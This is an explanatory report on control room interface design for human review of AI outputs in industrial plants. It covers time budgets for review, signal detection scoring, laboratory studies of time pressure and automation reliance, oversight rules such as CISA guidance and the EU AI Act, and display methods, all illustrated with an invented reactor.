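# Designing control room interfaces for quick and thorough human review of AI outputs

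## What operators review and how much time they have

In a control room, a small crew of operators watches and steers an industrial process such as a chemical plant, a power station or an electricity grid. Apart from radio or telephone reports from colleagues outside, almost everything they know about the process reaches them through an interface of screens, alarms and controls. Operators have received computer-generated advice for decades. Systems built on machine learning, and more recently on large language models (programs that write text in response to a request), now add diagnoses, forecasts, recommendations and summaries.

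An operator reviewing an AI output has to judge whether it is right and whether to act on it, often while the process keeps moving. An interface that makes review laborious can use up the time the operator needs to act, but errors can get through if approval takes no effort.

### Inside a control room

The equipment is at the lowest level. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow or voltage, and valves, pumps and breakers change them. Automatic controllers connect the two. A typical controller repeatedly reads the level in a tank, compares it with a target and moves a valve to reduce the difference. A large plant has hundreds of these control loops, and on a normal day they make most of the adjustments.

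A separate safety system backs up the controllers. It shuts the process down if a temperature or pressure crosses a fixed limit, whatever the controllers or operators are doing. Engineers try to give it its own sensors, logic and valves, so that one failure cannot disable both control and protection. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), written from the Halden research project on nuclear operation in Norway, lists diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods as the traditional safeguards for such systems. The nuclear industry has been sceptical of using even ordinary digital equipment in them, and Bye doubts that this part of a plant is ready for AI.

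Operators' screens show diagrams of the process with live values, graphs of how those values have changed, and a list of alarms. Each alarm signals that something has left its permitted range and needs a response. In a bad disturbance, alarms can come faster than anyone can deal with them. The crew follows written procedures for start-up, individual alarms and emergencies.

Crews divide the work differently by industry. In a chemical plant, one operator typically sits at the screens while field operators walk the site, read local gauges and turn valves by hand. A nuclear crew usually has one operator for the reactor and another for the turbine side, with a supervisor who directs both from the procedure. Grid control centres split the work by desk, for instance between balancing supply with demand and watching the transmission lines. A reviewer can therefore often ask a colleague for help,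 but the conversation takes time.

### Five kinds of AI output

An AI output is anything an AI system presents to the operator. The kinds of output below fail in different ways, which matters for interface design because a check that exposes a bad diagnosis may not expose a bad forecast. Several of the examples come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries.

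- An alert flags something abnormal, such as early signs of trouble in a pump. A wrong alert sends the operator after a fault that does not exist. The opposite failure is harder to review: if the AI overlooks a real fault, there is nothing on the screen to reject.
- A fault diagnosis names a cause. A wrong one generally fits the symptoms, which is why it is tempting. A rising temperature reading may mean lost cooling or a failing thermometer, and the reading alone cannot settle which.
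- A forecast gives a future value, such as electricity demand at six this evening. Nobody can compare it with the outcome at the moment of decision, so the operator can only look at its inputs and its record. Even a good record goes stale. CISA and its partners warn of "model drift", where accuracy falls because the plant has changed since the model's training.
- A recommended action can rest on a correct diagnosis and still be wrong. "Start pump B" is bad advice if pump B is in pieces for maintenance, or if starting it pushes some other part of the plant past a limit.
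- A language-model summary condenses an alarm list, a shift log or a procedure. It may contain an invented detail or put events in the wrong order. It may also leave out the one entry that mattered, and then every sentence the operator reads is true.

Engineers can also test conventional machine-learning models more thoroughly beforehand than language models. According to Bye, they can to some extent validate that a conventional model gives the same output for the same input, much as they can with other software. Language models are less predictable, and their builders usually add some randomness on purpose. Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that might please an AI engineer with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires.

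Asking a language model the same question again is therefore a poor check on its first answer. Verification, the part of review in which the operator compares an AI output with independent evidence, needs a source that does not share the model's mistake, such as a raw sensor reading or a colleague at the pump.

### What is in use in late 2026

The best-established uses of AI are in slower work. Utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

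Nuclear plants show a similar split. Bye separates uses of AI inside the control loop from those outside it. The loop includes the operators and the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Outside it, nuclear companies already use machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, work that Halden began in the 1990s. They also use language models to search and sort reports of past events. The users are mostly engineers with time to think. For uses inside the loop, Bye mainly asks whether a language model could filter alarms or help a crew diagnose the state of the plant, and whether it would have to be right every time or could usefully suggest causes for the crew to explore.

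One of Bye's few examples of AI inside the control loop is a machine-learning controller for the level in a chemical plant tank, which a classic controller could not control. After training, it worked perfectly in tests. But it adjusts the process itself and gives no advice, so the operator has no diagnosis or recommendation to review.

Grid operators have gone furthest in trying language models near the control room, though mostly as pilots and research:

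- California's grid operator set up a pilot with the software company OATI to help staff handle requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a prototype that still had to meet its performance targets. The work began with several months of listening sessions with more than 200 staff, as OATI told Latitude Media, and the vendor stressed that the tool was not really making predictions.
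- eGridGPT, a research assistant from a US energy laboratory, combines a language model with simulations of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists as intended uses sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour and running 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour.
- The Texas grid operator's white paper, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), puts real-time advice in the conditional: machine-learning decision support "can assist" operators. (A decision support system is software that advises and leaves the decision to the operator.)
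- The US energy department is paying for tools to support grid operators in real time, as reported by Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Funding is some way from deployment.

CISA and its partners describe the same pattern in general terms. They place predictive models close to the process, in controllers and supervisory systems, and language models typically in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Their list mixes established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is. They also report that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, so a plant can acquire AI outputs by buying new equipment.

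On this evidence, an operator today is much more likely to review a demand forecast or an equipment warning than a language model's diagnosis of a live emergency. Interfaces for emergencies are harder to design, though, and some of the research is moving toward them.

### The review time budget

Review gets whatever time is left over. Suppose the process is drifting towards some limit, such as an automatic shutdown, damage to equipment or a point beyond which the operator has no good options. The operator must first notice the AI output. After deciding, the operator must carry out the action, and then the plant takes time to respond. So:

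*time for review = time until the limit − (time to notice + time to act + time for the plant to respond)*

Our example is an invented plant with one reactor. The ingredients give off heat as they react, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The safety system has its own thermometers and shuts the reactor down at 190 °C.

In the urgent case, the main thermometer reads 180 °C and is climbing by 2 °C a minute. An AI output appears on the operator's screen: the thermometer is faulty, the reactor is fine, and no action is needed. The output is wrong. The thermometer reading is correct, a cooling-water valve has stuck half shut, and the automatic shutdown is five minutes away.

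The operator doesn't know that, but could find out. The safety system's temperature readings are rising as well, the water leaving the jacket is warmer than usual, and the pressure in the reactor is rising slowly. The right response is to open a standby cooling line.

| Step in the urgent case | Time |
|---|---|
| Until automatic shutdown | 5 min 0 s |
| Noticing the AI output | 30 s |
| Opening the standby cooling line | 1 min 0 s |
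| Cooling takes effect | 1 min 30 s |
| **Left for review** | **2 min 0 s** |

Two minutes is tight but workable for looking at three readings. The operator may have less, though, because heat speeds up most chemical reactions and the temperature may well start to rise faster. At 3 °C a minute, the shutdown is only 3 minutes 20 seconds away. The other steps still take three minutes, which leaves 20 seconds for review. A 50% faster rise cuts the review time by five-sixths. An operator who divides the remaining degrees by the current rate can therefore badly overestimate the time left to think.

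Better placement of the AI output helps operators notice it sooner, and a control within reach helps them act sooner, which leaves more time for review. Putting the three readings next to the diagnosis lets operators check more in the same two minutes. The interface cannot change how fast water cools the steel vessel. If the AI needs 40 seconds to produce its diagnosis after the temperature starts to rise, that part of the time budget is gone before the operator sees anything.

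If the operator accepts the wrong diagnosis, the safety system should still stop the reactor, but the batch will be lost, the plant will be down for hours, and it will have relied on its last line of protection for a problem the crew could have fixed. Rejecting the diagnosis whenever in doubt can also do harm. If the thermometer really is faulty, an operator who rejects the diagnosis and opens the standby line will chill a healthy reaction and may spoil the batch.

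Most review is more routine. In the invented plant's routine case, an operator receives 100 AI outputs over a shift, made up of maintenance warnings, forecasts and log summaries. Five of them are wrong. The operator has 60 minutes between other duties to review them, or 36 seconds each. If proper verification takes three minutes, the operator can verify 20 outputs in that time, and 20 picked at random will contain, on average, one of the five errors. The operator can therefore check every output briefly or a few carefully. No single output is urgent, but there is too little time over the shift to verify them all.

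### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

To compare interfaces, researchers need a way to score review. The usual one is signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s. The thing to detect, for present purposes, is a wrong AI output. A *hit* means rejecting a wrong output. A *miss* means accepting one, and this error is overreliance. A *false alarm* means rejecting an output that was right, which is a form of underreliance. The remaining possibility is accepting a right output, as one should. (The words need some care in a control room, where an AI alert with nothing behind it is also commonly known as a false alarm. Here the term belongs to the reviewer, and the AI's mistake is a false alert.)

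Two quantities come out of these counts. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is the reviewer's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the quality of the output. The standard formulas use the hit rate *H* (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects):

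*sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

Here are three imaginary reviewers working through the routine case, with 5 wrong outputs and 95 right ones:

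| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 1 | 19 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Accepting | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Discerning | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The strict and accepting reviewers are equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, but the strict reviewer needs less suspicion to reject an output. As a result, the strict reviewer catches one more error than the accepting reviewer but raises twelve more false alarms. The discerning reviewer is more accurate than both, catching as many errors as the strict reviewer and raising only as many false alarms as the accepting one.

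This distinction matters when judging interfaces. A warning banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might make reviewers stricter without making them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. They would catch more errors, so the banner would look like a success in a study that counted only caught errors. Whether the added strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do compared with rejecting a correct output. It may well be worthwhile when a reactor is at stake, but probably not for log summaries.

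Plain accuracy misleads even more. An operator who accepts all 100 outputs without reading them is right 95 times, while the strict reviewer is right 80 times. When errors are rare, any score that combines missed errors with false alarms rewards operators for not reading the outputs. Rare errors also make a real operator's hit rate hard to measure, since with five errors in a shift, one extra catch raises it by 20 percentage points.

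### What guidance and law ask of human oversight

The voluntary joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued on 3 December 2025 covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They want plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also ask owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs.

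The agencies advise owners to train staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. This closely matches the urgent case. They also advise operators to ask for explanations of how the AI reached its output, but concede that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial use.

The agencies also tell owners to learn how an AI's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a model screens 3,000 healthy readings and 2 faulty ones in a month. If it flags both faulty readings and 1% of the healthy ones, 30 of its 32 alerts are false. An operator could reasonably learn to dismiss these alerts and then miss a real fault.

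Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically.

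Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of this. An operator may have an override button but only 20 seconds to decide whether to use it, and it is debatable whether that counts as effective oversight. Bye raises a related doubt: "Can there be human oversight without human insight?"

These duties will not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use before the new date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

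An AI system in this category is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a term the European Commission interprets narrowly in its draft guidelines. In one example on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk. In another, a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is only one of several precautions and adds to the operator's options. The Commission adds that a false prediction from such a system does not cause an outage.

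That last argument addresses false alerts but not missed alerts or false reassurance in a control room that has come to depend on the tool. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly allows for this concern. Under it, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or optimisation are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. The classification of an AI that tells operators a dangerous reading is only a bad sensor would depend heavily on that last clause.

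This part of the law would not apply to the invented chemical plant anyway. The infrastructure category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. An AI system built into a regulated product can still count as high-risk under separate rules, which start on 2 August 2028.

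## How time pressure changes the way people use automated advice

The operator of the hypothetical reactor had two minutes to review a wrong diagnosis, or 20 seconds if the temperature climbed faster. With less time, people look at less information and settle for an answer sooner, because they can't do the same review six times as fast. An AI output on the screen already gives them an answer they can settle for.

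Most experiments on time pressure and automated advice use short laboratory tasks, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray image. Their results are mixed on whether a deadline makes people rely more on an automated aid. The evidence that hurried people check less is more consistent.

### Trading accuracy for speed

People who work faster generally make more mistakes, which inspection researchers call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Kee (2017) reviews several decades of mathematical models of it in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*. Inspectors can choose their own balance between speed and accuracy by deciding when to stop looking. In *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, Drury and Forsman (1996) measured the trade-off in twelve practised people in two ways, by letting them search until they had finished and by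 giving them a fixed time. The results of the two methods differed significantly in only one of fifteen comparisons. A plant could in principle measure the trade-off for its own operators and screens, though it would need many trials with planted errors.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues review earlier research on how people respond to deadlines. That research found that people work faster to meet a deadline and, as it gets stricter, also start to filter, which means attending to the information they think most important and skipping the rest. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, add that people tend to either speed up or filter, not both. Some fall back on habit, and a few ignore the deadline. Most of this research had students choosing between imaginary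 flats or gambles, so Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced managers about a hurried decision they had made at work. The managers reported six ways of adapting, and some thought the pressure had improved the decision.

People also respond to time pressure by switching to a simpler rule and basing their decision on the single most important point. This can work well. In the reactor example, an operator who checks only the safety system's thermometers will see their readings rising along with the main one's, which nearly rules out a fault in the main thermometer. But an operator who spends the 20 seconds studying the main thermometer's trend learns very little, because that is the instrument in dispute.

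People's estimates can also stay close to the first answer they saw, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, then two weeks later judged the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

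Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final answer as a weighted mix of the professional's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the professional's estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

The countdown did not increase the number of correct judgements that people abandoned after seeing the AI's estimate. In each condition, wrong AI estimates moved people to the wrong side of a clinically important threshold in 19 of 280 answers, or about 7%. Those answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best.

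### A simple model of error detection

A rough model shows what a deadline costs. Suppose an AI output is wrong, and the operator spends *t* seconds looking for evidence against it. The chance of finding the error is

*p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)*

where *τ* (tau) sets how slowly the operator gathers evidence. After *τ* seconds the operator has found the error with a probability of 63%. A larger *τ* means slower checking.

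The formula comes from research on visual search, and Kee traces it to work by Krendel and Wodinsky in 1960. If a searcher takes repeated looks, each with the same small chance *q* of finding the target, the chance of still having missed it after *n* looks is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which shrinks by the same proportion with every look. If a look takes three seconds and has a 5% chance of success, *τ* is just under 60 seconds.

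In the plant's routine case, the operator has 100 AI outputs to review and five of them are wrong. With *τ* at 60 seconds, the model gives:

| Review time per output | Time for all 100 | Chance of catching an error | Errors caught, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 s | 30 min | 26% | 1.3 |
| 36 s | 60 min | 45% | 2.3 |
| 60 s | 1 h 40 min | 63% | 3.2 |
| 180 s | 5 h | 95% | 4.8 |

In 60 minutes, the operator catches about 2.3 of the five errors. In half the time, the operator catches 1.3, a little more than half as many, because a check is most likely to reveal an error in its first seconds. For the same reason, checking every output briefly catches more errors than checking a few carefully. If the operator spent the same 60 minutes on 20 outputs picked at random, at three minutes each, they would catch only about one error.

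That comparison holds only if operators start gathering evidence in the first second, but in practice they must first read the output and open the right display. If this takes 20 seconds, 36-second reviews have 16 useful seconds each and catch about 1.2 errors across the shift, while 18-second reviews catch none. Looking briefly at everything then has almost no advantage left.

Gathering evidence faster helps as much as having more time. If a better display halved *τ* to 30 seconds, the operator would catch 3.5 errors in the same hour.

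This calculation is an illustration rather than a measured law, and its value of *τ* is assumed. The formula assumes random search, in which people forget where they have looked and may look there again. A perfectly systematic searcher, who never checks the same place twice, would cover 12 of 20 places in 36 seconds at three seconds each, and would catch three of the five errors on average. Kee describes later models in which real searchers fall between these two cases, with an imperfect memory of where they have looked.

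The model also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one who rejects everything. It assumes that reviewers will find any error if they have enough time, but the evidence needed to check a forecast may not exist until the next day.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

Unlike the model's operator, real people take the AI's reputation into account, and experiments that Rice and Keller published in 2009 suggest that time pressure can then sometimes help. A conference paper from the same work, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), describes a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. The researchers varied the time limit and how often the aid was right. People in a hurry depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened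 it when the aid was not.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises Rice and Keller's finding that time pressure improved performance with a highly reliable aid because people interfered less. Participants with plenty of time tended to disregard the aid and scored lower than it would have scored alone. Hurried participants followed its advice and equalled or beat its score. One explanation, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023), is that pressure uses up the mental resources people need to decide whether to rely on a system, so they decide by intuition.

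Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to reduce underreliance on very good systems. The method would be crude, because a shift in response bias leads people to accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.

Tunstall and Rice later found a further limit on this benefit. They varied both time pressure and how hard the targets were to find, and hurrying people into compliance helped less when the targets were easy. This makes sense, since a person who can see the target has little to gain from the aid.

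### Watching people search a suitcase

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded both how much people looked at and what they decided. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of luggage for a gun or a knife, and half the bags contained one. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. In half the trials, an aid indicated beforehand whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, with eight false alerts and one missed weapon in every 60 bags.

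The group with ten seconds got 90.4% of the bags right, and the group with five seconds got 83.7%. Sensitivity also fell, from 2.81 to 1.96 on a scale similar to *d′*, so the hurried group was worse at telling the bags apart. The extra errors were mostly missed weapons, partly because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". Similarly, the AI output in the urgent case recommends doing nothing, so an operator who hasn't decided when the time runs out has in effect accepted it.

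Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). They were better at the task than the aid was. Its advice did not reliably change their sensitivity, but it made them more willing to report a weapon, as expected from an aid with so many false alerts.

To track how participants searched, Rieger and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. Participants had to uncover it again with the mouse, through a window about a sixteenth of the size of the image. The hurried group moved about 30% faster. They uncovered about as much of the image as the other group when the bag contained a weapon, but stopped searching earlier when it didn't. People who had the aid also stopped sooner on weapon-free bags.

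A search ends when the searcher finds a weapon. If there isn't one, the searcher has to decide when to stop, and the deadline and the aid both affected that decision. An operator checking an AI's diagnosis has to make the same decision when every reading so far agrees with it, because the next reading could still contradict it.

Time pressure also made people depend on their expectations of where a weapon would be. Seven in ten weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants were equally accurate wherever the weapon was. With five seconds, they were almost five percentage points more accurate when it was in the usual quarter. A hurried operator who looks first where faults usually appear may do well with familiar faults and badly with new ones.

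Unlike Rice and Keller, Rieger and colleagues found that time pressure did not make participants more dependent on the aid. They suggest that their five-second limit was less severe than the limits in the earlier studies, and that their aid wasn't good enough to be worth depending on.

A second experiment from the same laboratory supports the latter explanation. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, had people look for letters in a simulated medical image, this time with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered people's sensitivity when they worked alone but did no measurable harm when they had the aid. This was because they followed the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly. Mouse records showed that they searched less when they were hurried and less when they had the aid. People using the aid still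 did worse than it would have done alone, however much time they had.

### When leaning on the aid makes sense

If the aid is right more often than a hurried person, following it seems rational. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) provide some of the best data for this argument in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

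The system's advice raised people's accuracy from 65% to 79% overall. After the two-second views, people changed their answers more often and the advice helped most. But at every viewing time, their final accuracy was more than twelve percentage points below the system's, so they would have scored better by copying its answer every time.

The routine case supports the same conclusion. Each output starts with a 5% chance of being wrong. In the simple model, finding no error lowers that chance to 2.8% after a 36-second check and to 3.8% after an 18-second check. Rejecting the output is then worthwhile only if a missed error is about 35 times as harmful as a needless rejection, or 26 times after the shorter check, and few mistakes in a log summary are that harmful.

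The argument is much weaker in an emergency because it depends on knowing the AI's accuracy in the present situation, and operators usually know only its average accuracy, if that. Laboratory experimenters set the aid's accuracy and the time limit separately, but in a plant one disturbance can affect both. A stuck valve limits the time to respond and also pushes the process into a state that may have been rare in the AI's training data. An AI that was right 95% of the time over a month of quiet shifts could be right far less often in the five minutes before a shutdown, when the operator would be relying on it after a month of good advice.

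Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if the operator's job is to catch the AI's few errors. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, many participants abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the system's wrong one. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% relative to first answers after two-second views and by 31% after ten-second views. These figures did not differ significantly, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference with only two system errors at each speed. Participants who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer in 33% of the error trials, compared with 7% for those who had been definite about their first answer. The images had disappeared by then, so participants could not recheck them as an operator usually can.

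Time pressure seems to make people worse at relying on an aid when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people's use of advice less appropriate and lowered their accuracy. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* found that people who accepted or rejected automated plans for uncrewed vehicles were less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25, and that showing more of the system's reasoning did not cancel the loss. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found more overreliance under pressure when the advice came first.

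In the last of these studies, people who overrelied more on the advice were also quicker on average. A supervisor who judges reviewers by how fast they clear the queue could therefore reward those who overrely more.

### From seconds in a laboratory to minutes in a control room

None of these experiments tested plant operators, and most of the participants were novices or students. Training probably helps, since reliance on the AI fell as experience rose in the pathology experiment. But more than half of those professionals had over 15 years in the field, and the AI's estimate still influenced them strongly.

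The experimental tasks are also simpler than diagnosis in a control room. A luggage screener knows what a gun looks like and has everything relevant in one picture, while an operator may have to work out which readings would contradict the AI and then find them on different screens. The operator's targets are also rarer. Half the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon, while one in twenty of the plant's routine outputs is wrong.

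High stakes may help the operator. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* also tested people who stood to lose money. They spent 40% longer than the comparison group on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Fear of a costly mistake can evidently slow people down, whereas a deadline speeds them up. An operator in an emergency feels both pressures, and it's hard to tell from these results which would have the stronger effect.

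Operators can sometimes also postpone the deadline, which participants facing a laboratory countdown can't do. In the reactor example, opening the standby cooling line gives operators time to check whether the thermometer is faulty, at the risk of spoiling the batch. An experiment that allows only "accept" and "reject" can't show whether people under pressure think of delaying.

Boussemart and colleagues tested a task closer to that kind of work. Sixteen people, mostly students, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions, either by hand or with a computer-generated plan that was valid but usually not the best. In the version with added time pressure, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to start again. The added pressure doubled the odds that people used the computer's help, but the study found no measurable drop in performance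 or change in strategy.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer after the new orders came, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The deadline seems to have caused this underreliance. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan and then changed one pair of missiles.

The laboratory results probably apply better to the routine case than to the urgent one. An operator with 36 or 18 seconds per output and a long queue works in conditions fairly close to these experiments, although the pressure comes from the number of outputs rather than a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues make the same reservation about pathology. The percentages won't carry over, but the habit of stopping early when nothing looks wrong may well. For the urgent case, the closest match among these studies is the 90-second missile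 replanning task, which involved sixteen people who did not have to run a plant at the same time.

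## Screens and alarms that show the state of the plant

An operator who already knows what the plant is doing has less to look up when an AI output appears. In the urgent case, an operator who has just watched the cooling fall behind can reject the "faulty thermometer" diagnosis within seconds. One whose attention was elsewhere must open the cooling display and interpret it, which could take most of the two minutes.

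In the simple model of error detection, a clear screen reduces the time spent opening displays and the evidence-gathering time *τ*. It also lets operators form their own judgment before they read the AI's. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who were sure of their first answer rarely switched to a wrong one.

This only works if the data on the screen does not come from the AI. Raw readings, and simple calculations from them, can show that a diagnosis is wrong. If the AI has already replaced the temperature reading it judged faulty with its own estimate, the screen will match the diagnosis whatever the reactor is doing.

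Many existing screens leave most of the interpretation to the operator. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes visits to three refineries, where researchers found no system that helped operators make decisions. The screens supplied data that operators had to combine themselves.

### Making the abnormal stand out

EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) describes a well-known way to design better screens. The consultancy PAS wrote it for EPRI, a research institute that serves the US power industry, after redesigning some screens at a coal-fired power station in Nebraska. ISA-101, a later standard from the International Society of Automation, covers many of the same topics.

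The method starts by limiting colour. Backgrounds are grey, equipment appears as plain two-dimensional shapes, and only alarms use alarm colours. On a quiet shift the screen is almost colourless, so one red or yellow mark is easy to see. The Nebraska station had used red and yellow for so many normal and abnormal conditions that, in the consultants' view, the colours no longer meant anything.

A value such as 180 °C is useful only to someone who remembers what the temperature should be. The redesigned screens put a pointer on a scale that marks the normal range and the alarm limits. The invented reactor's scale might show 160 to 172 °C as normal and the automatic shutdown at 190 °C, so an operator could see the pointer leave the normal range without recalling any numbers. To draw these scales, the team had to ask what was normal for each measurement. Nobody had asked that about any item on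 the station's old screens.

A pointer shows only the current reading, so important values also get a small graph of their recent history. If the invented reactor's temperature starts to climb faster, the graph bends upwards, and the operator can see that the time for review is shrinking. The graphs have to be on the screen permanently, because operators at the station, who could already build graphs on demand, told the consultants they had no time to do so when a problem came up.

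EPRI also recommends arranging screens in four levels, a scheme that ISA-101 shares:

- Level 1 is an overview of everything the operator is responsible for.
- Level 2 has the controls for one unit, such as the reactor and its cooling.
- Level 3 shows individual equipment in detail.
- Level 4 holds diagnostic information for troubleshooting.

If the overview stays visible while the operator works on the other levels, the operator can still notice a problem elsewhere. The operator can also follow the levels in order during verification. In the urgent case, the operator would see an abnormal reactor temperature on the overview, open the reactor's own screen to compare it with the cooling, and go down another level to examine the valve.

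At that point the screen should show the valve's commanded position and its actual position. In the invented plant, the controller has probably commanded the cooling valve to open fully, but the valve is stuck half open. The first version of the Nebraska screens showed such mismatches poorly, and operators missed several. The consultants redrew the two positions on a single scale and recommended an alarm for mismatches that persisted.

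### Displaying the physics of the process

Normal ranges and prepared screens work best for faults that someone anticipated. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help with unexpected ones. Its designers start with the physical constraints on the process, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and show them on the screen. An unforeseen leak or blockage still changes where mass and energy go, so a display of those flows can reveal it.

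Designers first describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts. For the invented reactor, the hierarchy might look like this:

| Level | The invented reactor |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finish a good batch and stay below 190 °C |
| Physical laws | Any heat that the cooling does not remove warms the reactor |
| Processes | Feeding, reacting, cooling |
| Equipment | Feed pump, cooling-water valve, standby cooling line, thermometers |
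| Physical details | Where the valve is and how far it has opened |

The operator can move up the table to see why something matters, and down to see how the plant does it. The valve is there to cool the reactor, and cooling keeps the heat in balance. The AI's diagnosis is about a piece of equipment, the thermometer, but it also has a consequence two levels up. If the reactor is fine, the cooling must be removing as much heat as the reaction produces. The operator can check that without first deciding whether the thermometer is right.

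The calculation is short:

*heat removed = water flow × 4.18 × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature)*

*temperature rise = (heat produced − heat removed) ÷ heat needed to warm the reactor by 1 °C*

The 4.18 is the number of kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C. Suppose that one ingredient flows into the reactor at a steady rate and reacts at once, producing 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Normally, 12 kg of cooling water passes through the jacket each second and warms by 20 °C, which removes about 1,000 kilowatts. With the valve stuck, only 6 kg passes through each second. It warms by 26.6 °C and removes only about 667 kilowatts, so the other 333 kilowatts stay in the reactor. If the reactor needs 10,000 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C, its temperature rises by 2 °C a minute.

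| | If the valve is stuck | If the thermometer is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Heat produced | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Heat removed | 667 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Rise expected from the heat balance | 2 °C a minute | None |
| Rise on the main thermometer | 2 °C a minute | 2 °C a minute |

An ecological display would draw the heat produced and the heat removed as two bars side by side. Equal bars would support the AI's diagnosis, but here the bar for heat removed is a third shorter, so the operator can see without arithmetic that the bars contradict the diagnosis. The water-flow reading alone would be less convincing, because a controller may rightly cut the flow when the reaction slows. Comparing the bars shows whether the remaining flow is enough.

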